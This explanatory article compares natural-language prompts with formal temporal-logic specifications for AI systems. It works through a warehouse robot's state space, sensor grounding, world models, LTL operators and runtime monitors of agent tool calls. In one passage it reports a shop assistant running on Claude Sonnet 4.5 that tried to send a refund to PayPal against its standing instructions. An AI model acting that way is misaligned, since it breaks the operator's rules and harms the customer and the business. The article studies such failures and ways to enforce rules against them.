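# Formal Safety Specifications and Natural-Language Prompts: Writing Temporal-Logic Rules for AI Systems

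## What a prompt does and what a formal specification does

A formal specification is a mathematical statement that defines which behaviours of a system are acceptable. Engineers write them mostly for machines whose failure would kill people or cost a great deal of money, such as aircraft controls and railway signalling, and then check the design against them. A prompt is text that a language model receives as input, such as a user's question or the standing instructions that a developer or operator places before every conversation. Language models now issue refunds, change airline bookings and plan the movements of robots, so people who want such a system to follow a rule have to choose how to express it, and their choice affects what anyone can know about the system's behaviour afterwards.

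Suppose a language model plans the movements of a warehouse robot that carries parcels from a shelf to a loading bay. The short route runs through an aisle where people walk, and a longer route goes around the aisle and meets nobody. The warehouse manager wants a rule about the aisle, and could write either "be careful around people in the aisle" or "the robot and a person are never in the aisle at once". Either would fit in a prompt, but only the second translates readily into mathematics, because it mentions only who is where, and when.

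### What the words do in a prompt

Google's glossary of generative AI defines a prompt as any text that someone enters into a large language model "to condition the model to behave in a certain way". Conditioning a model is weaker than commanding it. The model processes the manager's sentence together with the parcel list, the camera's description of the aisle and anything a passing worker has typed, and its output depends on all of these and on the numbers set during training. Models follow instructions as well as they do because of instruction tuning, an extra round of training on written instructions for a wide variety of tasks. No separate component checks each planned movement against the words "be careful".

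Someone therefore has to test the robot to find out what it will do. It might slow down, sound a horn, or wait at the entrance until the aisle is clear. It might also drive on at full speed because the only person in sight is at the far end. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023) point out in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* that traffic law has the same problem. Drivers owe one another "reasonable care", and in a driving test the examiner interprets the rules and watches for breaches. A prompt has no examiner, so nothing outside the model defines what counts as obeying "be careful" unless somebody writes a separate definition.

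Training cannot entirely close the gap between a written standard and a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which describes the company's standard for its own models, lists reasons for this. Real use produces situations that no training process covers, and a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new setting.

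Prompts also leave requirements unstated, and whether the output meets them depends on the model. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, including travel advice, and tested prompts that each stated half of the requirements for a task. In 41.1% of cases, the outputs met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. That share fell to 22.9% for requirements that apply only in particular circumstances, as most safety rules do. When prompts didn't ask for outputs that were easy to skim, moving from the May 2024 to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o made such outputs 48% less likely. These are old models, and the stronger ones in the study met more of the unstated requirements, so the share has probably risen since. But how a model handles an unstated requirement still depends on its training, so it can change when a developer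 switches models.

Stating the rule explicitly helps, but the model may still break it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a shop assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its standing instructions required refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card, but the model still tried to send a credit-card refund to the customer's PayPal account.

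### What a specification picks out

The formal version starts from a description of the warehouse. A state is a description of the system and its surroundings at one moment; here it might record where the robot is and whether anyone is in the aisle. A trace is a sequence of states, one possible history. The lecturer in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Advanced 6. Planning with Temporal Logic* calls it a timeline: a machine could do many things, and a trace is one run through them. Three short traces for the robot:

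- **Clear run.** Robot at the shelf, nobody in the aisle; robot in the aisle, nobody else there; robot at the loading bay.
- **Wait.** Robot at the shelf, a person in the aisle; robot still at the shelf, the person gone; robot in the aisle, nobody else there; robot at the loading bay.
- **Intrusion.** Robot at the shelf, nobody in the aisle; robot in the aisle, nobody else there; robot in the aisle, a person there too; robot at the loading bay.

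The rule against sharing the aisle admits the clear run and the wait, and it excludes the intrusion because of that trace's third state. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this way of sorting histories into a definition. A property, in their sense, is simply a set of infinite sequences of states, and a run that ends counts as repeating its last state for ever. Write R(s) for "the robot is in the aisle in state s" and H(s) for "a person is in the aisle in state s". The manager's rule is then the set

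P = { s₀ s₁ s₂ … : for every i, not both R(sᵢ) and H(sᵢ) }

and a formal specification is a statement, in some exact language, that picks out such a set of allowed traces.

Two people who check the same record of states will agree on whether the trace belongs to P, whatever the robot's planner was trained on and whatever reasons it printed. The intrusion trace breaks the rule even though it was the person who walked in, because R and H record presence, not fault. A manager who finds this unfair has to write a different rule. People who work on self-driving cars have disagreed over this kind of choice. Sogokon and colleagues recount how engineers at Mobileye, a company that develops driving technology, replaced "reasonable care" with five mathematically exact rules. They report that critics objected that these rules keep a car from causing accidents when they should make it avoid accidents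 altogether, a choice that "reasonable care" had left open.

*Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) separates the description of a task from the description of how to check a solution. For "solve x³ − x = 0", the equation provides both, since anyone can substitute the answer back into it. The rule against sharing the aisle also describes both the task and how to check it. "Be careful" describes only the task, so someone has to judge whether it was done.

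### From one history to the whole robot

Checking one recorded trace is easy, but the manager wants to know about future traces. These depend on the robot's policy, which is the rule by which it chooses its actions. A policy may be ten lines of code or a large neural network. The traces also depend on where people in the warehouse walk, so the calculation needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the surroundings respond to the robot's actions. Let T(π) be the set of all traces that can arise when the robot follows policy π in this world model. The robot meets the specification exactly when T(π) ⊆ P, meaning that every trace it could produce is allowed.

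A robot that never leaves the shelf passes this test but delivers nothing. The goal of making deliveries belongs in a utility function, which scores outcomes by how much the owner wants them. For example, it might give a parcel more points the sooner it arrives. These scores rank traces from worse to better, while the specification only divides them into allowed and forbidden. A robot can satisfy the specification completely, but a score with no upper limit can always be higher.

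A verifier is a procedure that establishes whether T(π) ⊆ P. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) base a programme for AI safety on a verifier, a specification and a world model, and stress that any guarantee holds relative to the world model. The classical technique for discrete systems is model checking. A model checker explores every possible execution of the model and either confirms that all satisfy the specification or returns a counterexample, a trace that violates it (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*).

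In the warehouse, the result depends on what the world model assumes about people. If the model lets a person step into the aisle at any moment, the checker rejects every policy that ever uses the aisle and returns evidence such as the intrusion trace. If the model assumes that nobody enters while the robot is inside, then waiting for an empty aisle passes, but the proof is only as reliable as that assumption. Sogokon and colleagues review an early application to unmanned aircraft, in which Webster and co-workers took three short passages from the roughly 15,000 words of Britain's Rules of the Air and checked a model of an aircraft's control system against them. One passage requires two aircraft approaching head-on to turn right. The result likewise depended on the formulas meaning what the regulator intended and on the model resembling the aircraft.

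### The two side by side

| | Prompt: "be careful around people in the aisle" | Formal specification: "the robot and a person are never in the aisle at once" |
|---|---|---|
| Who interprets it | The language model, in a way that its training determines and a new version may change | The logic fixes the meaning of the formula; people decide what counts as "in the aisle" |
| Unforeseen cases | The model improvises, often sensibly | The formula gives a verdict on any state it can describe, welcome or not |
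| Proof of compliance | None; tests yield a rate of good behaviour | Possible relative to a world model, if the verifier can cope with the system's size |
| What the author can express | Anything ordinary language can, including tact and caution | Facts that the states record, and their order in time |
| What the author must know | The task, and how the model tends to respond | The task, the logic, the set of possible states, and what the sensors can detect |
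| How an error shows | As odd behaviour in use, hard to trace to a particular word | As a counterexample if the policy is at fault; a wrong formula can pass every check |

A prompt can work better than a formal specification in an emergency that the specification doesn't cover. Suppose a worker collapses in the aisle and the robot is carrying a parcel that contains a defibrillator. The formula still forbids the robot to enter, while a language model with "be careful" in its prompt might well go in. An author who foresees the emergency can add an exception, but harm tends to come from cases that nobody foresaw.

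The limits on what a formal specification can express are more serious. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice harms someone depends on facts from all over the world, and people disagree about what harm is, so there is no short list of R's and H's to write down. Other requirements are precise but still can't be written this way, because no single history can violate them. Clarkson and Schneider showed this for certain security policies and for service agreements. An average delivery time over all runs, for instance, depends on many traces together, so a single slow delivery doesn't violate a requirement on the average.

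Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless rank the options on a scale from 0, no safety specification, to 7, a complete encoding of everything people might want. They place a natural-language specification interpreted by a black-box AI at level 2 and a hand-written formal specification of a few tractable properties at level 3. The ranking assumes that each approach succeeds at what it attempts. Although they advocate the formal approach, they put the aisle rule only one level above the prompt, and four levels lie above both.

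### Where temporal logic came from

The usual language for specifications of this sort is temporal logic, which adds to ordinary logic a few operators for time, such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Philosophers developed it in the late 1950s to reason about time in natural language, according to *Amir Pnueli* (Harel and Vardi, 2012), a memorial to the computer scientist who won the 1996 Turing Award for applying it to software.

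Pnueli (1977) objected in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* that the theory of the day judged a program by the result it produced when it stopped, whereas an operating system is not supposed to stop. Its correctness depends on how it behaves while running, such as whether a certain condition always holds or every request eventually gets a response. One of Pnueli's examples of an "always" condition is mutual exclusion. Two programs each contain a critical section, a stretch of code that they must not execute at the same time, and the requirement is that no reachable state has both programs inside their critical sections. The warehouse rule has the same form, with the robot and a person in place of the two programs and the aisle in place of the critical sections. Pnueli remarked that the framework extends to programs that move physical objects, and gave robots as an example, but kept to software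 in the rest of the paper.

Robotics adopted temporal logic later. Manganaris and colleagues report that by 2009 researchers had adapted methods for generating programs directly from temporal formulas to produce robot controllers, and that more recent work applies formulas to policies that neural networks learn. Their survey gives the example of a robot in an office building that must keep visiting two offices, visit the break room at some point, and never enter the conference room while it is busy.

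A trace can also be a record of an agent's tool calls, the commands by which a language model acts on other software. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) write temporal formulas over such records, for example that no refund may come before an approval. Their system compiles each formula into a finite automaton, a simple machine that changes its internal state as each call arrives. The same automaton can block a call before it takes effect or grade a recorded session afterwards. No language model takes part in the checking, so a given record always gets the same verdict.

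A specification has no effect unless a program checks or enforces it. When the refund policy was in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to break it. The policy held once Kamath and colleagues rewrote it as a condition on the refund tool and had a program test every call against it. A manager who pastes the aisle formula into the robot's prompt gains much less, because this only adds text to the prompt. To keep the robot out of an occupied aisle, a program has to check the planner's commands before they reach the motors, and it can act only on what the sensors detect about who is there.

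## Choosing the states and facts that the specification can mention

Before anyone writes a formula for the warehouse, an engineer has to decide what each state records, because a formula can forbid only what its states describe. The traces given earlier record where the robot is and whether a person is in the aisle, but not how fast the robot is moving. A slow approach to the aisle and a fast one therefore produce the same trace, and no formula over those states can forbid only the fast one.

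### Building the robot's state space

Suppose the engineer divides the floor into a grid of ten by ten cells, each two metres across, and four cells in a row form the aisle. The robot drives at two metres a second and the model advances in steps of one second, so the robot covers at most one cell per step. The state space is the set of all possible states. If a state records only the robot's position, there are 100. Adding whether a person is in the aisle makes 200, whether the aisle's gate is open makes 400, and whether the alarm is sounding makes 800:

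|S| = 100 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 800

Every further yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so ten more would bring it to 819,200. Facts with more than two values increase it faster. If the state replaces "person in the aisle", which has two values, with a record of which cell the person occupies, or that nobody is there, the new fact has 101 values and the total rises to 40,400. Tracking a second person the same way makes it 4,080,400. A model checker then has to combine these states with those of an automaton built from the formula. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) explains that this automaton can grow exponentially with the formula's length, though in practice it usually stays much smaller.

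The finer description can still be worthwhile. With only a yes-or-no fact about the aisle, the engineer had to assume either that a person might step in at any moment, which rules out every use of the aisle, or that nobody ever would. Once the state records each person's cell, the engineer can make the more believable assumption that people move at most one cell per step. The robot occupies the aisle for four steps, so it can safely set off whenever everybody is at least five cells away. When the alarm sounds, people may run, and at two cells per step the safe distance grows to nine cells. On this small floor, the robot would then nearly always have to wait.

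Dividing time into states takes as much care as dividing space. Tumova and colleagues describe several ways of turning continuous movement into a sequence of states, such as starting a new state whenever a relevant fact changes, or reading the facts at fixed intervals. A worker walking at 1.4 metres a second crosses the two-metre-wide aisle in about 1.4 seconds. If the engineer reads the facts only every two seconds, the crossing may never appear in the trace.

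A state can also leave out history that the system needs. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, the car's software classed objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or "other", and treated anything classed as "other" as stationary. Whenever it changed an object's class, it stopped using the record of where that object had been. It therefore had no past path from which to predict the movement of a person whose class kept changing. Uber later changed the software to keep the history.

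### From a camera image to a truth value

Formulas describe states through atomic propositions, which are basic facts that are true or false in each state. The engineer already has R for "the robot is in the aisle" and H for "a person is in the aisle", and can add O for "the gate is open" and A for "the alarm is sounding". A labelling function L assigns to each state the set of propositions that hold there. Four propositions allow 2⁴ = 16 such sets, so the 800 states fall into 16 groups, and a formula cannot distinguish between two states in the same group. For instance, R is false whether the robot is at the shelf or at the loading bay, so a rule about the loading bay needs its own proposition. A proposition can also compare a measured quantity with a threshold. Tumova and colleagues give the example "the robot is at a safe distance from a human", which can become true or false when either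 of them moves.

The specification treats H as either true or false, and in the building a sensor, program or learned detector has to determine which. The link between a proposition and whatever determines its truth value is called the proposition's grounding. For H, a camera above the aisle might take a picture, and a neural network trained to detect people would draw boxes on it and give each box a score between 0 and 1. A program would then discard the boxes that score below 0.5, work out where each remaining box touches the floor, and look up that point on a floor plan. If any of the points lay in the aisle, the program would set H to true.

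Suppose a worker crouches behind a pallet in the aisle and the network's score is 0.4. In the third state of the intrusion trace, the robot and a person are in the aisle together, but the checker receives "robot in the aisle, nobody else there". The trace it checks is therefore the clear run with one state repeated, which obeys the rule. The checker finds no violation, even though the formula is correct and was applied correctly. Let o(s) be the sensor readings in state s, and let ℓ be the program that turns them into a label. The verdict on the record is guaranteed to match the verdict on the warehouse only if ℓ(o(s)) and L(s) agree on every proposition in the formula, in every state of the run.

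Self-driving cars have failed even when the rule was sound, because a fact the rule depended on was given the wrong truth value. After a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, it registered a frontal impact as a side impact. A frontal impact should have made it stop where it was, but it pulled over to the kerb and dragged the woman about 20 feet, as Fox Business reported in *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. A person can also supply the wrong truth value. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, that stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still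 out. There was no crash, and investigators have not yet determined the probable cause.

About a month earlier, in December 2025, Waymo had recalled the software of 3,067 cars over a different fault with the same result. The cars already had a feature for moving out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, an update changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then judged that they were blocking a priority vehicle and drove past a stopped school bus. Because the update changed when the cars used this feature, a proposition that depends on predictions needs to be retested after every update.

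### Exact and learned predicates

A switch on the gate grounds O almost exactly, without any learning. H is harder because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a person, so a learned model has to decide. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* that using a separate detector for each concept is brittle, and that every new concept may require another detector. They instead use a pretrained image encoder, a network that turns each picture into a list of numbers so that similar scenes get similar lists. The engineer supplies reference pictures of, for example, a gripper holding an object, and the proposition counts as true when the current picture's list is within a distance ε of the nearest reference picture's list.

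The choice of ε trades missed detections against false alarms. In a simulated driving task, with the threshold that best balanced the two, the detector caught 83% of the moments when the car was at its goal, and 87% of its positive verdicts were correct. When Kapoor and colleagues chose a threshold meant to reduce misses, the detector caught 93% of those moments, but the share of correct positives fell to 79%. This would be a good trade for H, since a false alarm makes the robot wait and a miss may lead to a worker's injury. But the safer error depends on how the rule uses the proposition. If the engineer replaces H with "the aisle is clear" and lets the robot enter when that is true, false positives become the dangerous error. The safe default for missing data also depends on the proposition, so when the camera fails, H should default to true and "the aisle is clear" to false.

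Learned propositions depend on what the encoder can tell apart. On recordings of real robots, Kapoor and colleagues' monitor got the order of a task's phases right in four of five episodes and failed in the other, where two phases looked alike. *PlatoLTL* (2026), which concerns training agents to follow temporal formulas, notes that learning such detectors requires training data covering the states the system will encounter. Crouching workers are rare, so ordinary warehouse footage will contain few of them.

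One way to handle uncertainty is to include it in the state. Tumova and colleagues describe planners that keep a probability distribution over where the robot might be, so that a rule can require the robot to slow down whenever its position is too uncertain. Some facts, such as a worn brake, have no sensor, so a monitor has to infer them from later behaviour. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define a diagnoser for such a hidden fault as a function that must report the fault within D steps after it occurs and must never report one that hasn't happened. A large D may be acceptable for scheduling repairs, but not for stopping a robot before it reaches a person.

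### Outputs and outcomes

The engineer could write a rule about the planner alone: whenever H is true, never command the robot to drive into the aisle. This rule relates the planner's inputs to its outputs, and a program can check it from the planner's log. But the outcome the manager wants is that the robot and a person never share the aisle.

Suppose the robot is one metre from the aisle, moving at v = 2 metres a second, when a worker steps in. The detector reports it at once and the planner immediately commands a stop. If the brakes slow the robot at a = 1 metre per second squared, it needs

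v² / 2a = 4 / 2 = 2 metres

to stop, and ends up a metre inside the aisle beside the worker. The planner obeyed the output rule, and the outcome happened anyway. Dalrymple and colleagues make the general point that without a world model, a verifier can establish only facts about inputs and outputs. Brakes, floors and people have to be in the model before anyone can prove something about collisions.

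The grid model gets this case wrong as well, because it assumes the robot halts the moment it receives the command. The engineer could add the robot's speed to the state, which would turn 800 states into 2,400 if there were three possible speeds. Or the engineer could count R as true in any cell from which the robot might not stop short of the aisle. That keeps the 800 states and makes the robot wait further back. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend erring in this direction, with a model that allows for more than can really happen. The extra possibilities slow the robot down somewhat, but leaving out a real one can make a proof false in the actual building.

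An engineer who specifies outcomes also doesn't have to define what makes a detector correct. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people can formalise the safety of a whole self-driving car even where they can't formalise correct object recognition. The proof still needs an assumption about how often and in what circumstances the detector fails.

### Hand-written and learned world models

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of getting a world model by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. The warehouse examples are illustrations.

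| Level | World model | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | A planner trained on past deliveries |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network that predicts the next camera images |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, which people test against models of their own | A network that proposes models of foot traffic and gives due weight to published ones |
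| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | A readable program for how workers walk, with every line reviewed |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of physical law | A braking model derived from mechanics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A rule that holds however people and brakes behave |

Levels 0 and 5 both lack a model, level 0 because nobody has stated the assumptions and level 5 because the proof doesn't need any. The aisle rule can't reach level 5 if the robot ever uses the aisle, because a proof without assumptions can't rule out a person walking in.

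Dalrymple and colleagues place hand-written models at level 4 or 5. That seems generous for a grid where people walk one cell per step, since nobody has derived that assumption from physics, but anyone can read it and dispute it. Learned models can cover systems too complex to describe by hand, but many learning methods produce confident errors in unfamiliar situations. A language model could write the world model as a program that people then inspect, though the program's predictions might not be accurate enough. One system can also mix levels, with a strict model of its hardware and a looser one of people. For people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the possible behaviours without probabilities, as the one-cell-per-step assumption does, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them.

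Dalrymple and colleagues give several replies to the objection that the world may be too complex to model. A model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. The AI systems they worry about most would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so the world must be predictable enough for someone to model it. Every approach to safety also relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. They argue that if no model is accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nothing else can ensure it either.

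The argument from powerful planners is the weakest of these. It suggests that an accurate model could exist, perhaps inside the AI, but not that people could read or audit it. It is also barely relevant to ordinary accidents, because a robot can run over a worker without predicting anything. The point about hidden assumptions is much stronger, but making it means accepting that a guarantee may be impossible for some specifications, whatever the method.

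Work on better models is under way at ARIA, the British research agency Dalrymple was affiliated with when the paper appeared. In *Safeguarded AI*, the agency's programme plan of May 2026, Ammann wants a common mathematical language for systems whose states need not be finite or discrete, and whose behaviour may be random or unknown. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will still have to audit. The plan also calls for checks during operation that compare incoming observations with the model. In the warehouse, such a check would raise an alert when a worker crosses two cells in one step.

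### The states of a software agent

For a language-model agent that handles refunds, a state can include the agent's tool calls so far, the files it has changed and the approvals it has received. If the state records whether someone has approved a refund for each order and whether the agent has issued one, each order has four possible combinations, and ten orders together have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576. If a rule applies to each order separately, a checker can test one order at a time, with four combinations for each.

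Grounding is easier here because a program can read a call's name and arguments exactly, but it can still go wrong. "The manager has approved this refund" should depend on an entry that only the approval system can write, because a customer can type those words into the chat. A program that checks "the agent writes only inside the project folder" can miss a write outside the folder if it doesn't follow a shortcut that leads there. A proposition about meaning, such as "this message reveals a customer's address", may need a learned detector, which has the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as H.

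Logs can also be faulty. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) studies records in which entries are lost, repeated, swapped with a neighbour or replaced by wrong ones. It mentions that messages from NASA's Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order. Repeated and swapped states don't affect the aisle rule, because it applies to each state separately. A lost state can hide a violation of that rule but can't create one, whereas a wrong entry can do either. "No refund before an approval" is more fragile, since swapping the two entries turns an allowed history into a forbidden one, or the reverse. Under a limit of one refund per order, a repeated refund entry makes it look as if a compliant agent broke the rule.

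Outputs produce the expected outcomes more reliably here than in the warehouse, because a refund call usually moves the money. They are less reliable when the agent runs a script it has written. The log shows one call, but the files deleted depend on the script and on what is on the disk. To forbid the deletion of customer records, the engineer must either model what the script will do or control the delete operations themselves and record them in the state.

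## Writing prohibitions in temporal logic

Once the engineer has decided what the states record, the rules are usually short. Engineers can write them in linear temporal logic (LTL), the form of temporal logic that Pnueli applied to programs. It is "linear" because each formula describes one trace at a time, a sequence of states without branches. The formulas below use in_aisle instead of R for "the robot is in the aisle" and person_in_aisle instead of H for "a person is in the aisle".

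### The operators and their exact meaning

Every atomic proposition is a formula. If φ and ψ are formulas, then so are ¬φ (not), φ ∧ ψ (and), φ ∨ ψ (or), φ → ψ (implies), Xφ (next), Fφ (eventually), Gφ (always), φ U ψ (strong until) and φ W ψ (weak until). Many authors draw X, F and G as a circle, a diamond and a square. Take a trace s₀ s₁ s₂ … and a position i in it:

- An atomic proposition p holds at i if the label L(sᵢ) contains p.
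- ¬φ holds at i if φ does not. φ ∧ ψ holds if both parts do, and φ ∨ ψ if at least one does.
- φ → ψ holds at i if φ is false there or ψ is true there.
- Xφ holds at i if φ holds at i + 1.
- Fφ holds at i if φ holds at some position j ≥ i.
- Gφ holds at i if φ holds at every position j ≥ i.
- φ U ψ holds at i if ψ holds at some j ≥ i, and φ holds at every position from i up to but not including j.
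- φ W ψ holds at i if φ U ψ does, or if Gφ does.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0. Some of these operators can be defined from others. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) starts from ¬, ∧, X and U and treats the rest as abbreviations. For example, Fφ is short for true U φ.

Suppose the robot is standing still when an alarm sounds. Someone resets it, and the robot drives off along the long route. The trace has four states, and the last one repeats for ever:

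s₀: stopped
s₁: stopped, alarm
s₂: stopped, reset
s₃: none of the propositions is true

| Formula | Holds? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ¬alarm | Yes | The alarm is silent in s₀ |
| stopped ∧ alarm | No | The alarm is silent in s₀ |
| alarm → reset | Yes | The alarm is silent in s₀, so nothing has to follow |
| X alarm | Yes | The alarm sounds in s₁ |
| F reset | Yes | Someone resets the robot in s₂ |
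| G stopped | No | The robot is moving in s₃ |
| stopped U reset | Yes | The robot is stopped in s₀ and s₁, and the reset comes in s₂ |
| ¬in_aisle U gate_locked | No | The gate never locks |
| ¬in_aisle W gate_locked | Yes | The gate never locks, but the robot never enters the aisle |

A formula without a temporal operator applies only to the first state, so alarm → reset holds here. G(alarm → reset) fails because the alarm sounds in s₁ and nobody resets the robot in that state. G applies only to the shortest formula after it, so brackets can change a rule's meaning. Manganaris and colleagues print the conference-room rule from their office example without brackets, as G busy → ¬in_room. Taken strictly, this means that if the room is busy at every moment, the robot is not in it at the first moment. The rule they describe is G(busy → ¬in_room). Such mistakes are common even among people with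 training in LTL, and Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) found the most errors when people turned English into formulas.

### A forbidden region

The rule about sharing the aisle is

G ¬(in_aisle ∧ person_in_aisle)

The condition inside the brackets holds in 16 of the grid model's 800 states (4 × 1 × 2 × 2), which combine four aisle cells, a person present, and either value for the gate and for the alarm. These 16 states are a forbidden region, a set of states that the system must never enter. To verify the rule, a verifier only has to check whether the robot can reach any of them by any route.

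### Prohibitions that depend on history

Suppose the gate keeps people out of the aisle while it is locked, and the manager doesn't want the robot to enter before the gate is locked. The state now has to record whether the gate is locked instead of whether it is open, so there are still 800 states. But no forbidden region over these states captures the rule, because the robot can reach the same state with or without breaking it, depending on what happened earlier. If the robot is in the aisle and the gate is unlocked, the robot may have broken the rule, or someone may have locked the gate before the robot entered and unlocked it since.

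LTL can express the rule as

¬in_aisle W gate_locked

The formula holds if the gate locks and the robot then enters, but it fails as soon as the robot enters before the gate has locked. If the gate's lock is broken and the robot takes the long route all day, the formula still holds, whereas the version with U would fail because the gate never locks.

The engineer can also turn this rule back into a forbidden region by adding one bit of memory to the state. The bit m starts at 0, becomes 1 in the first state where the gate is locked, and stays 1 from then on. The 800 states become 1,600. In 400 of these the gate is locked while m is still 0, which can't happen, so 1,200 remain. The rule is now

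G ¬(in_aisle ∧ m = 0)

and a verifier can check it in the same way as the rule about sharing the aisle. Leslie Lamport describes this device, a history variable, in a later note on the 1977 paper *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. Lamport prefers proofs without history variables, since what a program does next depends on its current state and not on its past, but accepts that they may be necessary when the requirement itself concerns the past.

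A program can work out from the formula what it has to remember. Amjad and colleagues study one method, formula progression, which takes a formula and the current state and computes what the rest of the trace must satisfy. For ¬in_aisle W gate_locked, there are three cases. If the gate is locked now, the formula becomes "true", because the rest of the trace can be anything. If the gate is unlocked and the robot is outside the aisle, the formula stays the same. If the gate is unlocked and the robot is in the aisle, the formula becomes "false", because nothing later can repair the violation.

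Only these three remaining formulas can occur, however long the trace. A finite automaton for the rule therefore needs only three internal states, one for each formula. When a model checker combines the automaton with the warehouse's states, the effect is the same as adding the bit m.

Some formulas need more than a list of remainders. "Visit both offices infinitely often" never becomes true or false after finitely many states, so its automaton needs a rule for accepting infinite traces. A Büchi automaton has marked states and accepts a trace if it passes through a marked state infinitely often. Manganaris and colleagues give a three-state example for this formula, which returns to its marked state each time the robot has visited both offices. Every LTL formula has an equivalent Büchi automaton.

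The gate formula leaves two gaps that the manager may not want. First, it allows the robot to be in the aisle in the same state in which the gate first locks. If states are a second apart, the robot may have crossed the entrance before the bolt closed. Writing ¬in_aisle W (gate_locked ∧ ¬in_aisle) requires the gate to be locked in at least one state before the robot enters. Second, the original formula stops applying once the gate first locks. If the gate must stay locked for as long as the robot is inside, the right rule is G(in_aisle → gate_locked), which is a forbidden region and needs no memory.

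### After an alarm, stay stopped

The manager also wants the robot to stop when the alarm sounds and to stay stopped until someone resets it. The obvious translation is

G(alarm → (stopped U reset))

Because U is strong, this formula requires a reset after every alarm. If everybody has left the building and nobody comes back, a robot that stands still for ever breaks the rule, although it does exactly what the manager asked. A verifier whose world model allows for this possibility will reject every policy, unless the robot can somehow prevent the alarm. Replacing U with W removes the requirement:

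G(alarm → (stopped W reset))

But φ W ψ starts at the present position, so unless the reset comes in the same state, the robot must already be stationary in the state where the alarm sounds. A robot that is driving at that moment has broken the rule before it can react. The X operator gives it one step:

G(alarm → X(stopped W reset))

The table compares the three versions. In each trace the last state repeats for ever.

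| Trace | With U | With W | With X and W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing; standing, alarm; standing, reset; driving | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Standing; standing, alarm; standing | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Driving; driving, alarm; standing; standing, reset; driving | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Standing; standing, alarm; standing; driving | Fails | Fails | Fails |

One step may still be too few. A robot travelling at 2 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 1 metre per second squared, takes two seconds to stop. Each step in the model lasts one second, so the formula needs two X operators. More than two would make the rule too permissive, because each extra X allows the robot to drive for another second after the alarm.

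The version with X also handles an early reset differently. If someone presses reset in the state where the alarm first sounds, the reset counts in the versions with U and W, so the robot never has to stop. With X, that reset comes too early to count. Each state with an alarm also starts the obligation again, so if the alarm is still sounding when someone presses reset, the robot has to wait for a reset after the alarm has gone quiet. The manager would probably want this but should confirm it, since the English sentence doesn't specify it.

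Tumova, in *Formal methods for robot planning*, gives a rule of nearly the same shape. Whenever a robot spots danger, it must go directly to the staircase and wait for an "all clear" before continuing:

G(danger → X(staircase U all_clear))

Here too, the U makes the robot responsible for a signal that someone else has to send. A strong until makes more sense when the robot can cause the event itself. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) uses G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)) for a robot that must deliver each object before it picks up another. The formula accepts a pickup followed by a delivery, and rejects two pickups followed by one delivery. The robot can reasonably be held at fault if it never delivers the object. This formula also needs the X, because ¬pickup is false in the state where the pickup occurs.

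### Safety properties and liveness properties

Lamport's 1977 paper also introduced the distinction between safety and liveness properties, which is now central to the subject. A safety property rules out some bad event, and a liveness property requires some good event to happen at some point. Lamport took both words from Petri nets, a graphical way of modelling processes that run side by side, where they have different technical meanings. Formally, a property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix. A bad prefix, as Tripakis explains in *Safety and Liveness* (2019), is an opening stretch of a trace after which no continuation can satisfy the property. The first three states of the intrusion trace are a bad prefix for the rule about sharing the aisle.

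In Alpern and Schneider's matching definition, a property is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that satisfies it. "The parcel is eventually delivered", written F delivered, meets this definition because even after a thousand states without a delivery, the parcel could still arrive in the next one.

Many formulas are neither. The formula stopped U reset is equivalent to

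(stopped W reset) ∧ F reset

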